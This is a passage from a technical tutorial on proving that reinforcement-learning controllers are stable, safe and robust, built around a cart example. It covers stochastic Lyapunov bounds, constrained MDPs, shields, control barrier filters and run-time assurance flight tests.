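A quantity with a falling average is unlikely to rise far above its starting value. If the average of $V$ never exceeds its starting value $V(x_0)$, then $V$ can reach $c$ in at most a fraction $V(x_0)/c$ of runs.

Suppose the cart's wheels slip at random, disturbing its velocity in proportion to its speed, with noise strength $s$. The average rate of change of $V$ under the gentle policy is $-e^2 - (1 - s^2/2)v^2$, which is negative away from the target if $s$ is below about 1.4. With $c = 4/9$, a cart that starts at rest 10 cm from the target converges with probability at least 97%, and one that starts at rest 20 cm away converges with probability at least 86%.

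This noise disappears when the cart stops. If the floor vibrates constantly, the cart can never settle exactly, and $V$ rises on average when the cart is very close to the target. Su and colleagues have a version for such cases, in which $V$ must fall on average only outside a small set, and the system reaches that set with a stated probability. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves a related property for optimal policies in random systems. This property, recurrence, roughly means that the system keeps returning to a neighbourhood of the target. As in the deterministic case, the guarantee depends on the discount factor.

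### Why more dimensions are so hard

If a verifier splits each variable's range into 32 parts, it must check about a thousand boxes for a pendulum, which has two variables, and about $10^{18}$ for a full quadrotor, which has twelve.

Training also gets harder. Even for cart-pole, the region of attraction that Li and colleagues found fills less than 1% of the training box, so nearly all random samples miss it. When they replaced their sampling method with random sampling, every cart-pole run failed. When they kept their method but skipped the step that removes counterexamples, sampled trajectories converged in every run, but no run passed formal verification. A policy can therefore behave well in every test while the function meant to certify it still violates the required conditions.

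With twelve variables, Li and colleagues could not remove all the violations. Even after extended training, longer searches kept finding new counterexamples. They also simulated more than a million trajectories from the candidate region, and all converged. If the starting points were independent random draws, then with 95% confidence at most about three in a million would fail to converge, but a starting point that fails could still lie anywhere in the region.

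## Safety constraints and how they are enforced

Safety means keeping a system out of states that its designers consider unacceptable. A system can converge to its target and still pass through such a state on the way. The proof that the gentle policy brings the cart to its target from every state did not include the wall. A cart that passes the 1 m mark at 3 m/s towards the wall needs 2.25 m to stop, so it will crash under any policy.

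### A budget, a probability or an invariant

The most common way to add safety to reinforcement learning, according to Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, is the constrained Markov decision process. Besides its reward $r_t$, each step has a cost $c_t$, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the designer sets a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

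Many algorithms enforce a safety limit by giving the policy a weighted penalty for unsafe behavior. They raise the weight while the policy exceeds the limit and lower it when the policy stays below, so the designer doesn't have to guess a fixed penalty such as 4,920 points.

But the budget limits only the average number of collisions. With $d = 0.01$ collisions per episode, a policy may cause about 100 collisions in 10,000 episodes and still comply. The fast policy that crashes once in a thousand runs easily meets this budget, so training would still select it over the cautious one.

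A designer can instead limit the probability that an episode contains any violation. With a limit of 0.01, about 100 episodes in 10,000 may contain a collision, however many collisions each contains. When the cost counts collisions, a cost budget of 0.01 per episode is stricter than this limit, even though Goodall and Belardinelli criticise cost budgets for enforcing safety only in expectation. An episode with a collision has a cost of at least 1, so an average cost of 0.01 allows collisions in at most 1% of episodes.

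The budget guarantees much less if it is larger than 1, or if the algorithm discounts costs like rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a crash on the hundredth step has a discounted cost of about 0.00003, so a policy that crashes at the end of every ten-second run would be well within a budget of 0.01.

The strictest requirement is an invariant, a condition that must hold at every step of every run. For the cart it is $\Box\,(p > 0)$, and a single crash in 10,000 episodes violates it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) uses the term "provably safe" only for methods that give hard guarantees of this kind during both training and operation.

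Engineers can't guarantee an invariant when there is always some chance that the cart will hit the wall, as with the slipping brakes. They can prove at most a limit on the probability of a crash. A cost budget requires the least prior knowledge, because the learner needs no model and learns which actions incur costs by trying them.

### During training and after it

An agent can safely learn about crashes by crashing in a simulator, but not on a real machine. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) counted safety violations during training on ten simulated control tasks. They compared DDPG, with a penalty for violations in its reward, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), an algorithm designed for constrained decision processes. Each algorithm violated the safety condition in eight of the ten tasks.

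CPO was safer on only some tasks. It averaged 22 violations per training run on a racing task, compared with 4,956 for DDPG, but 9,906 on a pendulum task, compared with 92 for DDPG. It had more violations than the algorithm with the simple penalty in five of the ten tasks.

A policy that trains on a physical robot needs protection from the first step, when it is still close to random. A safety guarantee for training doesn't necessarily cover deployment, or the reverse. A cost budget may hold only once training has converged, and a component that prevents crashes during training no longer does so if engineers remove it afterwards.

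### States from which the cart can still stop

To guarantee that the cart never reaches the wall, engineers need a set of states that the cart can always remain in. This set has to exclude more than the wall itself. For example, when the cart is 0.5 m from the wall and moving towards it at 2 m/s, no action can stop it in time.

A set is forward invariant for a given closed loop if every run that starts in it stays in it. It is control invariant if some policy makes it forward invariant. The set of all states with $p > 0$ is not control invariant, because it contains the state of the cart at 0.5 m, from which no policy can keep $p > 0$.

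Let $w$ be the cart's speed towards the wall. Braking at 2 m/s², the cart stops after $w^2/4$ metres, so from 2 m/s it needs 1 m. The control invariant set therefore consists of the states with

$$p \ge \frac{w^2}{4}$$

together with all states off the wall in which the cart is at rest or moving away. To keep the numbers round, a stop at exactly 0 m counts as safe here.

Computing the set takes one line of school mechanics for the cart, but in general it is hard. The most general method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, solves an equation for the largest such set, even under bounded disturbances. Krasowski and colleagues report that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which makes it infeasible beyond about four. Other methods handle more variables but compute a smaller set or one with a simpler shape.

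### A shield for the cart

A shield checks each action the policy selects and replaces any that could take the system out of the invariant set. Suppose the cart is moving towards the wall at 2 m/s, and the policy selects full acceleration towards the wall for the next 0.1 seconds. The cart would cover 0.21 m, reach 2.2 m/s, and then need another 1.21 m to stop. The action is therefore safe only if the cart is at least 1.42 m from the wall.

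If the position sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1 m, a cart that reads 1.42 m may really be at 1.32 m. The shield can then allow the action only at readings of 1.52 m or more. The same calculation gives a threshold for coasting:

| Action for the next 0.1 s, at 2 m/s towards the wall | Distance covered | Speed afterwards | Distance needed to stop | Total | Lowest reading at which the shield allows it |
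|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accelerate towards the wall at 2 m/s² | 0.21 m | 2.2 m/s | 1.21 m | 1.42 m | 1.52 m |
| coast | 0.20 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.00 m | 1.20 m | 1.30 m |
| brake at 2 m/s² | 0.19 m | 1.8 m/s | 0.81 m | 1.00 m | any (this is the fallback) |

The proof that the shielded cart never crashes is a short induction. Suppose the cart is in a state from which full braking would stop it in time. If the shield allows the policy's action, the cart will still be in such a state 0.1 seconds later, because the shield checks this before allowing the action. If the shield rejects the action, the cart brakes for 0.1 seconds and can still stop in time by continuing to brake. So if the cart starts in a state from which it can stop in time, it will always be in one.

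This argument holds for any policy, whatever its size, even if it contains a bug or is still learning. Engineers have to prove only that the shield (a few lines of arithmetic) and its fallback (a brake) are correct.

The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes as a framework in which control can switch from an unverified advanced controller to a backup to keep the system safe. Engineers usually verify the backup in advance. Mehmood and colleagues show that run-time checks can replace this proof, so the backup can also be hard to verify. Aerospace engineers call such arrangements run-time assurance.

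The shield would also keep the fast policy from crashing, and the policy would still have a higher average than the cautious one. In a normal run from 4 m, the fast policy starts braking at 3 m, and the shield never intervenes. In the one run in a thousand where it brakes too late, the shield applies the brakes shortly before the cart reaches the target. The cart overshoots, stops short of the wall and can drive back.

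The shield's calculation relies on a model of the cart. If the motor has only 80% of its rated strength, the cart needs 1.51 m to stop from 2.2 m/s, not the 1.21 m that the shield calculates. The engineers can plan for the weaker motor, but the shield must then reject full acceleration at any reading below 1.82 m. Each uncertainty they cover makes the shield more cautious, and too much caution leaves only trivial behaviour. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that stays at the side of the road forever.

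There may also be no safe action left. The induction does not cover a cart that someone switches on at 0.9 m while it is rolling at 2 m/s. Other agents can cause the same problem, for example if a second cart follows so closely that braking for the wall causes a rear-end collision. Designers of autonomous cars often weaken the requirement to what Krasowski and colleagues call legal or passive safety, which does not count unavoidable collisions that somebody else causes.

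### Barrier functions

The cart's shield does nothing until the last moment and then brakes at full power. A control barrier function makes the restriction gradual. It is a function $h$ that is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it, and for which some available action always satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

with a positive constant $\alpha$ (more general versions allow a curve). The margin $h$ may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it. It can therefore never fall faster than $h(0)\exp(-\alpha t)$, which approaches zero without crossing it. A barrier function resembles a Lyapunov function, but $h$ only has to stay above zero, so the system is free to wander about inside the set.

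For the cart, $h = p - w^2/4$ is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. If $u$ is the acceleration towards the wall, the condition becomes

$$u \le \frac{2\alpha h}{w} - 2$$

The condition requires full braking at the edge of the set, where $h = 0$. When the cart is 2 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, $h$ is 1 m. With $\alpha = 1$, the cart must already brake at 1 m/s², but with $\alpha = 5$ it can still use any acceleration the motor can deliver. A smaller $\alpha$ gives a smoother ride but leaves the policy less freedom.

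A program called a safety filter applies the condition at every step by choosing the permitted action closest to the policy's output. When the physics is linear in the action, as it is in many systems, finding that action is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Finding a suitable $h$ is much harder, especially when obstacles move.

The theory also assumes that the filter acts continuously, while a real computer acts in steps. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) bounds the resulting error for a simple system whose velocity the policy sets directly. There, $h$ may fall below zero by an amount that vanishes as the time step shrinks. The system is then guaranteed to stay only within a set slightly larger than the intended one, so engineers should add a margin.

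### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues found 47 papers on provably safe reinforcement learning and sorted them by how their methods change the policy's actions. Suppose the cart moves towards the wall at 2 m/s, the position reading is 1.40 m, and the policy selects full acceleration towards the wall. The shield allows at most 0.93 m/s² in that direction.

- Action replacement swaps the unsafe action for some safe one, which may be the fallback (full braking) or a random choice from the safe range.
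- Action projection picks the safe action closest to the request, here 0.93 m/s² towards the wall.
- Action masking restricts the policy beforehand, so that it can only choose safe actions.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues, 2018) gave shields their name in reinforcement learning and used them to replace unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues wrote the safety requirement in temporal logic, translated it into an automaton, and used model checking to determine which actions are safe in each state. The learner submits a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. If none of the listed actions is safe, the shield picks a safe action at random.

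This method can enforce requirements that depend on history, such as the order in which a robot visits rooms. However, Krasowski and colleagues note that it works only for small, discrete state spaces. It also needs what Goodall and Belardinelli call a safety abstraction, a deliberately conservative model that includes only the parts of the environment needed to decide what is safe.

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three approaches on an inverted pendulum and a simulated planar quadrotor. They used five versions of standard learning algorithms with ten random seeds each, and gave every method the same precomputed invariant set. The provably safe versions never violated the safety condition, while the unprotected ones kept violating it even after training had converged.

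On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least often. Penalizing the learner each time the safety mechanism intervened improved both replacement and projection. With this penalty, both outperformed the average unprotected learner, so enforcing safety did not reduce reward in this test. One likely reason is that the protected learners explored a smaller set of actions and spent less time on useless ones.

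Projection tends to choose actions on the edge of the safe range, which leaves few safe actions at the next step. If the sensor reads 0.1 m too high, the cart that accelerates at 0.93 m/s² ends up on the boundary of its invariant set, where only full braking is safe. Small numerical errors could then make the optimisation problem unsolvable, so the researchers recommend keeping a fallback controller ready.

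Masking works well when there are only a few discrete actions to check. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues' version requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range. For the cart, this would limit acceleration to between −0.93 and 0.93 m/s² and rule out hard braking, the safest action available.

These results come from two small stabilisation tasks, and the researchers call for harder benchmarks before anyone concludes that replacement is best. As expected, there were no violations, because the proof rules them out for disturbances within the assumed bounds.

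### REVEL

A shield built before training has to suit any policy the learner might produce, so it is often more restrictive than necessary. Anderson and colleagues' method, REVEL, updates the shield as the policy improves. When they tried existing verifiers on the networks from their benchmarks, none could verify any network within half an hour, so it was impractical to update the shield by verifying the new network after every round of training.

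REVEL avoids verifying the network by combining three parts: a neural policy $f$, a simple shield policy $g$ that consists of a few linear rules, and an invariant $\phi$ that proves $g$ safe. The combined policy is

$$\text{if every possible next state after } f(s) \text{ lies in } \phi, \text{ do } f(s); \text{ otherwise do } g(s)$$

Training repeats three steps:

1. Train a network to imitate the current shield, so that learning starts from safe behaviour.
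2. Improve the network by ordinary reinforcement learning. The shield and the invariant stay fixed, so the combined policy remains safe.
3. Build a new shield that imitates the improved policy as closely as linear rules allow, and prove it safe with a new invariant.

The verifier checks only linear rules. For these, it can apply bound propagation to a whole range of coefficients at once, which proves that every rule in the range is safe.

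REVEL outperformed a version with a fixed shield on four of the ten tasks, two of them by a wide margin. In a cruise-control task, where a car should follow another as closely as possible, the policy with the fixed shield was the first to slow down. REVEL's policy closed the gap faster without crashing, while the policies trained with DDPG and CPO hit the car in front. REVEL matched or beat DDPG on seven of the ten tasks.

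On eight of the tasks, REVEL spent an average of 87% of its computing time building shields. On one of them, this took about seven hours, compared with 16 minutes for training the network. REVEL also relies on a hand-written worst-case model of each environment, which it does not correct during training.

### Training with a filter and deploying without one

Some engineers prefer not to run a filter on the finished robot because it takes computing time and needs accurate estimates of the robot's state, which are hard to get from a walking humanoid's noisy sensors. Yang, Werner and colleagues therefore used a barrier filter only in simulation. Their method, CBF-RL, corrects the policy's unsafe actions during training and subtracts reward whenever it has to correct one.

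They first tested it on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| neither | not tested | 51.4% |

A policy trained with the filter but no safety reward does worse when the filter is removed than a policy trained without a filter. The filter corrected the policy's mistakes during training without penalizing it, so the policy never learned to avoid them. The safety reward seems to account for nearly all the success when policies run without a filter, since adding the filter during training raised the success rate by only 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance. Training with the filter helped more when the researchers added random disturbances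 to the motion (91.7% against 87.6%), and the filter also prevented collisions during training.

The researchers then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the physical machine without a filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed steps 30 cm high, but it caught its feet on them and stumbled when using a policy trained without the barrier terms.

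These demonstrations are impressive, but the method offers no guarantee after deployment. Yang and colleagues write that the policy has internalised safety, yet about 7% of simulated test runs without the filter still failed. Removing the filter replaces an invariant with a fairly high probability of failure that has no proven bound.

### When nobody has a model

Recovery-based shielding is meant to provide a run-time shield without a hand-written model or fallback. Goodall and Belardinelli's version, RECREG, trains a task policy to collect reward and, alongside it, a backup policy only to minimise the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. At step $t$, the shield allows the task policy's action if the probability of a later violation, assuming the backup takes over immediately afterwards, is below a threshold $\epsilon_t$. Otherwise, the backup acts.

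The thresholds must add up to no more than the total risk $\epsilon$ that the designer accepts. For a ten-second cart run of 100 steps and a total risk of 1%, each step gets a threshold of 0.01%. If the shield instead allowed a 1% risk at every step, a crash during the run could become more likely than not.

The strength of the guarantee depends on what the designer knows. If the transition probabilities are known exactly, RECREG can calculate the risks and guarantee that the limit is met from the start of training, provided the backup policy can meet it from every starting state. If RECREG has to estimate the probabilities from data, the guarantee is statistical. It can also learn the risk of each action directly, without a model, but then the estimates are guaranteed only to converge eventually. Early in training, an untrained backup policy may be no safer than the policy it replaces.

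The proofs cover problems with a finite number of states. For larger problems, Goodall and Belardinelli combined the method with a neural network that learns to predict the environment. This version reliably reduced violations in their experiments, but its guarantee depends on the network's predictions being well calibrated. Such a shield still needs a model, but the model can be learned from data instead of built by an engineer.

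### Run-time assurance in physical tests

*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of a learned policy and a barrier filter on real hardware. The task was to fly a small spacecraft around another one and inspect it from all sides. The researchers used quadrotors instead of spacecraft and flew them in a cage along scaled-down versions of the orbits. The filter enforced speed limits, a maximum distance, and a minimum distance of 10 m between the spacecraft's centres. The rule against collisions used the same stopping-distance formula as the cart's.

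The policy was trained without any of these constraints. In a run where the filter used the simulated spacecraft's position, the filter often had to slow the spacecraft down. The spacecraft then used less fuel but did not inspect all the points.

In a harder test, Dunlap and colleagues used a conventional controller that steered straight at the other spacecraft, and fed the filter the quadrotor's measured position. The filter prevented a full collision and held the spacecraft near the 10 m boundary, but the spacecraft still crossed it. The barrier had no allowance for measurement error. They suggest using robust barrier functions, which include one.

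Full-size aircraft have flown with both simple and more refined forms of run-time assurance. The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses to test experimental flight controls. From late 2022, AI agents flew it under a safety system from the 1990s. The Air Current reports that the system monitors more than 200 limits. If the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot.

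The X-62A's safety arrangement is close to the Simplex architecture, with a person as part of the fallback. Edwards Air Force Base reports 21 test flights, including mock dogfights in which the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

Abrupt handovers are disruptive, however. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a smoother system called Guardrails on the same aircraft in September 2024. At each moment, its computer simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state, usually a level 180-degree turn, and finds the smallest safety margin $h$ along the way. This replaces the hard problem of computing an invariant set in advance. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command, giving the backup the weight

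$$\lambda = \exp(-\beta \max(0, h))$$

where $\beta$ is a tuning constant. Far from every limit, $\lambda$ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally. When $\beta h = 1$, the backup has a weight of 37%, and at the boundary it has complete control. The researchers prove that the aircraft in their model then never leaves the safe set.

In five flights and 14 test points, a human pilot tried to break limits on acceleration, altitude and position, separately and in combination. In one test, he tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the Guardrails filter kept the aircraft between them. Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 points. A pilot trying to break the limits is probably a tougher test of the filter than a policy trained to fly well, but the flights did not include a learned policy.

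In the acceleration test, the real aircraft's measured acceleration briefly exceeded the limits of 0.2 and 4 g by a fraction of a g. The pilot had pulled back hard on the stick to demand far more than the limits allowed. The proof guarantees that the acceleration stays within the limits only in the researchers' simplified model, where it approaches the commanded value without overshooting, so limiting the command also limits the acceleration.

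## Which guarantees imply which

Engineers may have a proof of one property when they need another. In 2022, Xu and colleagues listed the relation between robustness, safety and generalisation among the field's open questions. A few cart policies show that none of robustness, stability and safety implies either of the others, but some implications hold under extra conditions, which engineers can check.

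### Counterexamples on the cart

A policy can be robust to observation errors without being safe or stable. For example, a policy that always accelerates towards the wall at 2 m/s², whatever it observes, is perfectly robust by the usual measure of sensitivity to observation errors, because no sensor error can change its actions. But it crashes every time and never settles at the target. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) bounds how much false readings can increase a policy's safety cost, and this bound is zero for constant policies like this one.

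Robustness always means that a particular property holds despite errors. The example works because the property there is that the chosen action stays the same. If the property is instead that the cart stays clear of the wall, robustness does imply safety, because the possible errors normally include an error of zero.

Safety with a perfect sensor does not imply safety with an inaccurate one. Suppose the cart approaches the wall at 2 m/s and brakes at full power once its measured distance from the wall falls to 1 m. With an exact reading, it stops just at the wall. If the sensor reads 0.1 m too high, the cart starts braking at 0.9 m and hits the wall at $\sqrt{4 - 3.6} \approx 0.63$ m/s.

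A safe cart may also never reach its target. A policy that brakes the cart to a stop and then does nothing is as safe as any policy can be, but a cart that starts from rest at 4 m stays there. The target is stable in the weaker sense, because a cart resting at the target and pushed to 0.2 m/s stops after 1 cm. The target isn't asymptotically stable, because the cart never returns to it.

Stability doesn't imply safety either. With an unlimited motor, the gentle policy, $a = -(p-2) - 2v$, brings the cart to the target from every state. If the cart starts 0.2 m from the wall and moves towards it at 2 m/s, the equations give its position after $t$ seconds as

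$$p(t) = 2 - (1.8 + 3.8t)\exp(-t)$$

This falls to about −0.25 m after half a second, so the cart would have to pass through the wall to reach its target. Braking at 10 m/s² would have stopped it in time, but the policy's braking command never exceeds 5.8 m/s². The springy policy can crash even from a start where the ordinary motor could easily have kept the cart safe. From rest at 6 m, the cart builds up so much speed that it hits the wall at more than 1.5 m/s.

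The springy policy also shows that a stable policy is not always robust, because badly timed sensor errors of 5 cm can drive it 21 cm to either side of the target.

| If the cart is… | is it also… | Counterexample | When it does follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| robust | safe? | always accelerates towards the wall | staying off the wall is part of what must hold under every disturbance |
| robust | stable? | the same policy | staying near the target and settling there are part of what must hold |
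| safe | robustly safe? | starts braking at a reading of exactly 1 m | a barrier condition holds for every disturbance in the set |
| safe | asymptotically stable? | stops wherever it is | a Lyapunov function exists as well |
| stable | safe? | springy policy from rest at 6 m | the start lies in a Lyapunov region without unsafe states |
| stable | robust? | springy policy with 5 cm errors | the Lyapunov function falls under every disturbance, except very near the target |
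| correct in each checked decision | safe over a whole run? | brakes only within 0.5 m of the wall | the checks are derived from an invariant set |

### One function for all three requirements

A cart that starts in the gentle policy's certified region, $V \le 4/9$, can't leave it, so it stays above 1.33 m and never touches the wall. The stability proof therefore also proves safety, but only for carts that start in that region.

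With a little more algebra, the same function covers sensor errors. Let the position reading be off by $d$, where $d$ can change at any moment but never exceeds 5 cm in either direction. With $e = p - 2$ as before, the policy becomes $a = -(e+d) - 2v$, and

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -(e^2 + v^2) - (e+v)\,d$$

The error term can outweigh the first term only when $\sqrt{e^2+v^2}$ is at most about 0.071. In those states $V$ is below 0.009, so $V$ falls until it reaches 0.009 and never rises above that value again. Since $V$ is at least $e^2$, the cart is then within 9.5 cm of the target, which is inside the 10 cm band. The errors also use up a little of the motor's strength, so the certified region shrinks to $V \le 0.42$.

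From any start in this region, the cart therefore stays off the wall, reaches the band and remains there despite the errors, and with an accurate sensor it converges to the target. This proves with one function that the cart meets all three of its original requirements, assuming the motor adjusts continuously. The 9.5 cm bound is loose, since errors of 5 cm can never push a cart that starts at rest on the target more than 5 cm away.

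Many tasks require a system to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states, but not to settle at the goal. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) studies this requirement, called reach-while-avoid. A certificate for it is a function whose value starts below a threshold, exceeds the threshold in every unsafe state, and falls by at least a fixed amount at each step until the system reaches the goal. The system can't enter an unsafe state because the value would have to rise. If the function also has a lowest possible value, it can't keep falling forever, so the system must reach the goal within a limited number of steps, which the fixed amount helps determine.

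### Robust barriers and single decisions

A barrier function $h$ proves robust safety if, in every state of the safe set, some action satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h \quad \text{for every disturbance in the set}$$

The same action has to work for every disturbance, because the policy acts without knowing which one has occurred. Suppose a robot is moving too fast to stop and can't tell whether an obstacle is slightly to its left or slightly to its right. There is a safe action for each position, but no single action is safe for both.

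Checks of single decisions can also prove that a whole run is safe, provided that the rule forbids dangerous actions early enough to prevent a later accident. Suppose engineers prove that a policy always brakes at full power within 0.5 m of the wall. Every decision passes this check, but a cart that reaches that distance at 2 m/s still hits the wall at 1.4 m/s because the rule requires braking too late.

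Krasowski and colleagues state the missing condition, which is that an action counts as verified only if every state it could lead to is safe and has a verified action of its own. If the first state has a verified action, the system can always continue safely, by the same induction that proves the cart's shield correct. If engineers forbid the actions that the shield would reject, they can check a policy one decision at a time with an ordinary network verifier, because the invariant set already accounts for later steps.

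The ACAS Xu properties did not come from such a set. In one of the collisions that Bak and Tran found, the aircraft was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the network turned it back into that path.

### Safety filters can interfere with stability

Adding a filter to make a stable policy safe changes the closed loop, so the policy's stability proof no longer applies to the filtered system. Suppose a robot can set its velocity directly and always heads straight for its target, with a round obstacle in the way. If the robot meets the obstacle at the point farthest from the target, the filter cancels the policy's forward command and the robot stops there permanently. It slides round the obstacle and reaches the target if it arrives slightly to one side of that point.

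Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that such unwanted resting points all lie on the boundary of the safe set. Under the paper's conditions, a system with two state variables and a bounded obstacle has an odd number of them, and so at least one. Of these $2l - 1$ points, $l$ are saddle points like the one behind the round obstacle, which trap the system only from exceptional starts. The other $l - 1$ attract every trajectory that comes close. In one example with a non-convex obstacle, attracting points exist whichever stabilising policy the designer chooses. Filters can also make a system circle forever or drift away without limit.

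*Independence of Closed-Loop Equilibria and Stability* (2024) shows that the system's resting points and their stability do not depend on which barrier function describes a given safe set. To change them, the designer has to change the policy, the safe set, or how the filter measures which action is "closest".

*Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) gives simple tests for linear systems with a single straight limit, such as a wall. For the gentle policy with an unlimited motor, the test finds no extra resting point, because the policy pushes the cart away when it stands at the wall and the filter has nothing to cancel. For moderate filter settings, the paper's conditions also guarantee that the filtered cart converges from every state.

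Other systems fail these tests, and some of them have trajectories that run along the edge of the safe set and never come back. If such a system has only one control input, changing the linear policy or the filter setting doesn't remove the problem. When the tests can be passed, the researchers show how to compute a policy that stays stable with the filter on. They demonstrate the tests on a model of a mid-size aircraft with a limit on its roll rate, and a standard controller already passes. They leave nonlinear systems and systems with several simultaneous limits to future work.

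### What robustness and safety cost in reward

Safety constraints and robustness can conflict because the best policy that satisfies a safety constraint is often exactly at the limit. Liu and colleagues prove that this happens whenever some unsafe policy earns more reward than the best safe one and the policy can switch between modes of behaviour. For example, if a cart may crash in at most 1% of runs and driving faster earns more reward, the best policy drives just fast enough to crash in 1% of runs. Any sensor error that adds risk then takes it over the limit.

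The experiments used simulated robots and a standard constrained learning algorithm. In one task, a car earns reward for driving fast but must stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit. Without attacks, the trained policy earned a reward of 561, with an average violation cost of 0.2 per episode. An attack that fed it small false readings, chosen to maximise its reward, raised the reward to 625 and the violation cost to 184. Someone monitoring only the reward would have thought the car was doing better than usual.

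Training against these reward-maximising readings reduced this cost to nearly zero but lowered the normal reward by 11%, to 498. In a second task, where the car circles inside a safe zone, the normal reward fell by 39%, from 447 to 275. Policies trained with Zhang and colleagues' sensitivity penalty kept nearly all the reward in this task (436), but under the attack designed to cause violations, their cost was 126, against 39 for the policy with no robust training. Making a policy's actions less sensitive therefore did not make it robustly safe. *TCRL* (2026) extends training for constrained policies to errors linked from one step to the next, like those that push the springy cart off its target.

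For robustness without safety constraints, the cost in reward varies widely. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated walking robots with eight methods and tested each method on each robot against 2,328 learned attackers. Three of their comparisons show the range:

| Robot | Change in training | Reward without attack | Lowest reward under attack |
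|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | adds Zhang and colleagues' penalty to another robust method | 6,403 → 4,800 | 185 → 4,444 |
| HalfCheetah | adjusts the weight of that penalty during training instead of fixing it | 4,903 → 4,983 | 3,796 → 4,802 |
| Hopper | the same adjustment | 3,555 → 2,276 | 1,129 → 1,074 |

In Walker2d, normal reward fell by a quarter, while reward under attack rose by a very large amount. Both rewards rose in HalfCheetah and fell in Hopper, though the Hopper results vary a lot between runs, so the small loss under attack may be chance. Robustness clearly doesn't reduce normal reward by a fixed amount. The rewards measured under attack are only upper bounds on the worst-case reward, since a better attacker might do more damage.

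Andam and colleagues also correct the constant in Zhang and colleagues' bound on lost return. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the constant rises from about 19,800 to 20,000, so the bound is about as loose as before.

Guaranteeing safety need not reduce reward below what the best safe policy could earn. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a perfect filter, which blocks an action only if it could take the system out of the largest possible invariant set. A learner that keeps the filter on during and after training can do as well in the long run as the best policy that never violates the safety constraint. The result requires that all runs start inside the set and that the environment not change over time.

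The theorem compares the learner only with safe policies, so an unsafe policy may still earn more reward. Oh and colleagues trained approximate filters because a perfect one is impractical to compute beyond a handful of state variables, and their test environments have more than 40 observed quantities. One filter simulated a fallback manoeuvre before allowing each action and had no violations in two driving tasks with five training runs each, while another that relied on a learned safety estimate allowed some. With either filter, the learner's final reward was at least as high as without one.

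Training with the filter on may also help with unwanted resting points, where the system gets stuck behind an obstacle. Mestres and colleagues study filters added to a fixed policy that doesn't account for the obstacle. A policy trained with the filter on earns little reward while it is stuck, so it can learn a way round.

### What a verification claim must state

Since so few implications hold without conditions, "this policy is verified" means little by itself. A usable claim has to specify five things:

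- **The property.** "The cart never touches the wall" is a property, but "the cart is safe" could also mean that it rarely crashes.
- **The states.** The proof for the gentle policy covers starts with $V \le 0.42$. It doesn't cover a start from rest at 4 m, although the policy works well from there.
- **The disturbances.** The claim must give their size and how they may change over time, and say which quantities it treats as exact.
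- **The time horizon.** A proof may cover one decision, ten seconds or all future time.
- **The probability.** The property may hold in every case or with a calculated probability. If the evidence comes from samples, the claim also needs a confidence level.

How much safety a probabilistic guarantee provides depends on both the probability and the time horizon. If each decision is safe with probability 99.99% and failures are independent, a cart that makes ten decisions a second has less than a 3% chance of running for an hour without a failure.

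The full claim for the gentle policy is that the cart never touches the wall, reaches the 10 cm band and stays there permanently. The claim covers every start with $V \le 0.42$ and position errors of up to 5 cm that may change at any moment, assuming everything else is exact.

Bak and Tran's safety proof for ACAS Xu holds only under specific conditions. They proved the version with rounded inputs safe for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. With the original networks, they found a collision at 964 feet per second. The proof also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at top speed get 2,400 feet closer in that time, and the collision zone is only 1,000 feet across, so they could pass through it between checks.

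## What a proof about a policy assumes

The claim about the gentle policy assumes that everything except the position reading is exact, which is never true of a real cart. To trust a real system because of a proof, engineers need an argument with four premises:

1. The policy meets the specification in the model.
2. The model covers the real environment.
3. The specification captures the requirement.
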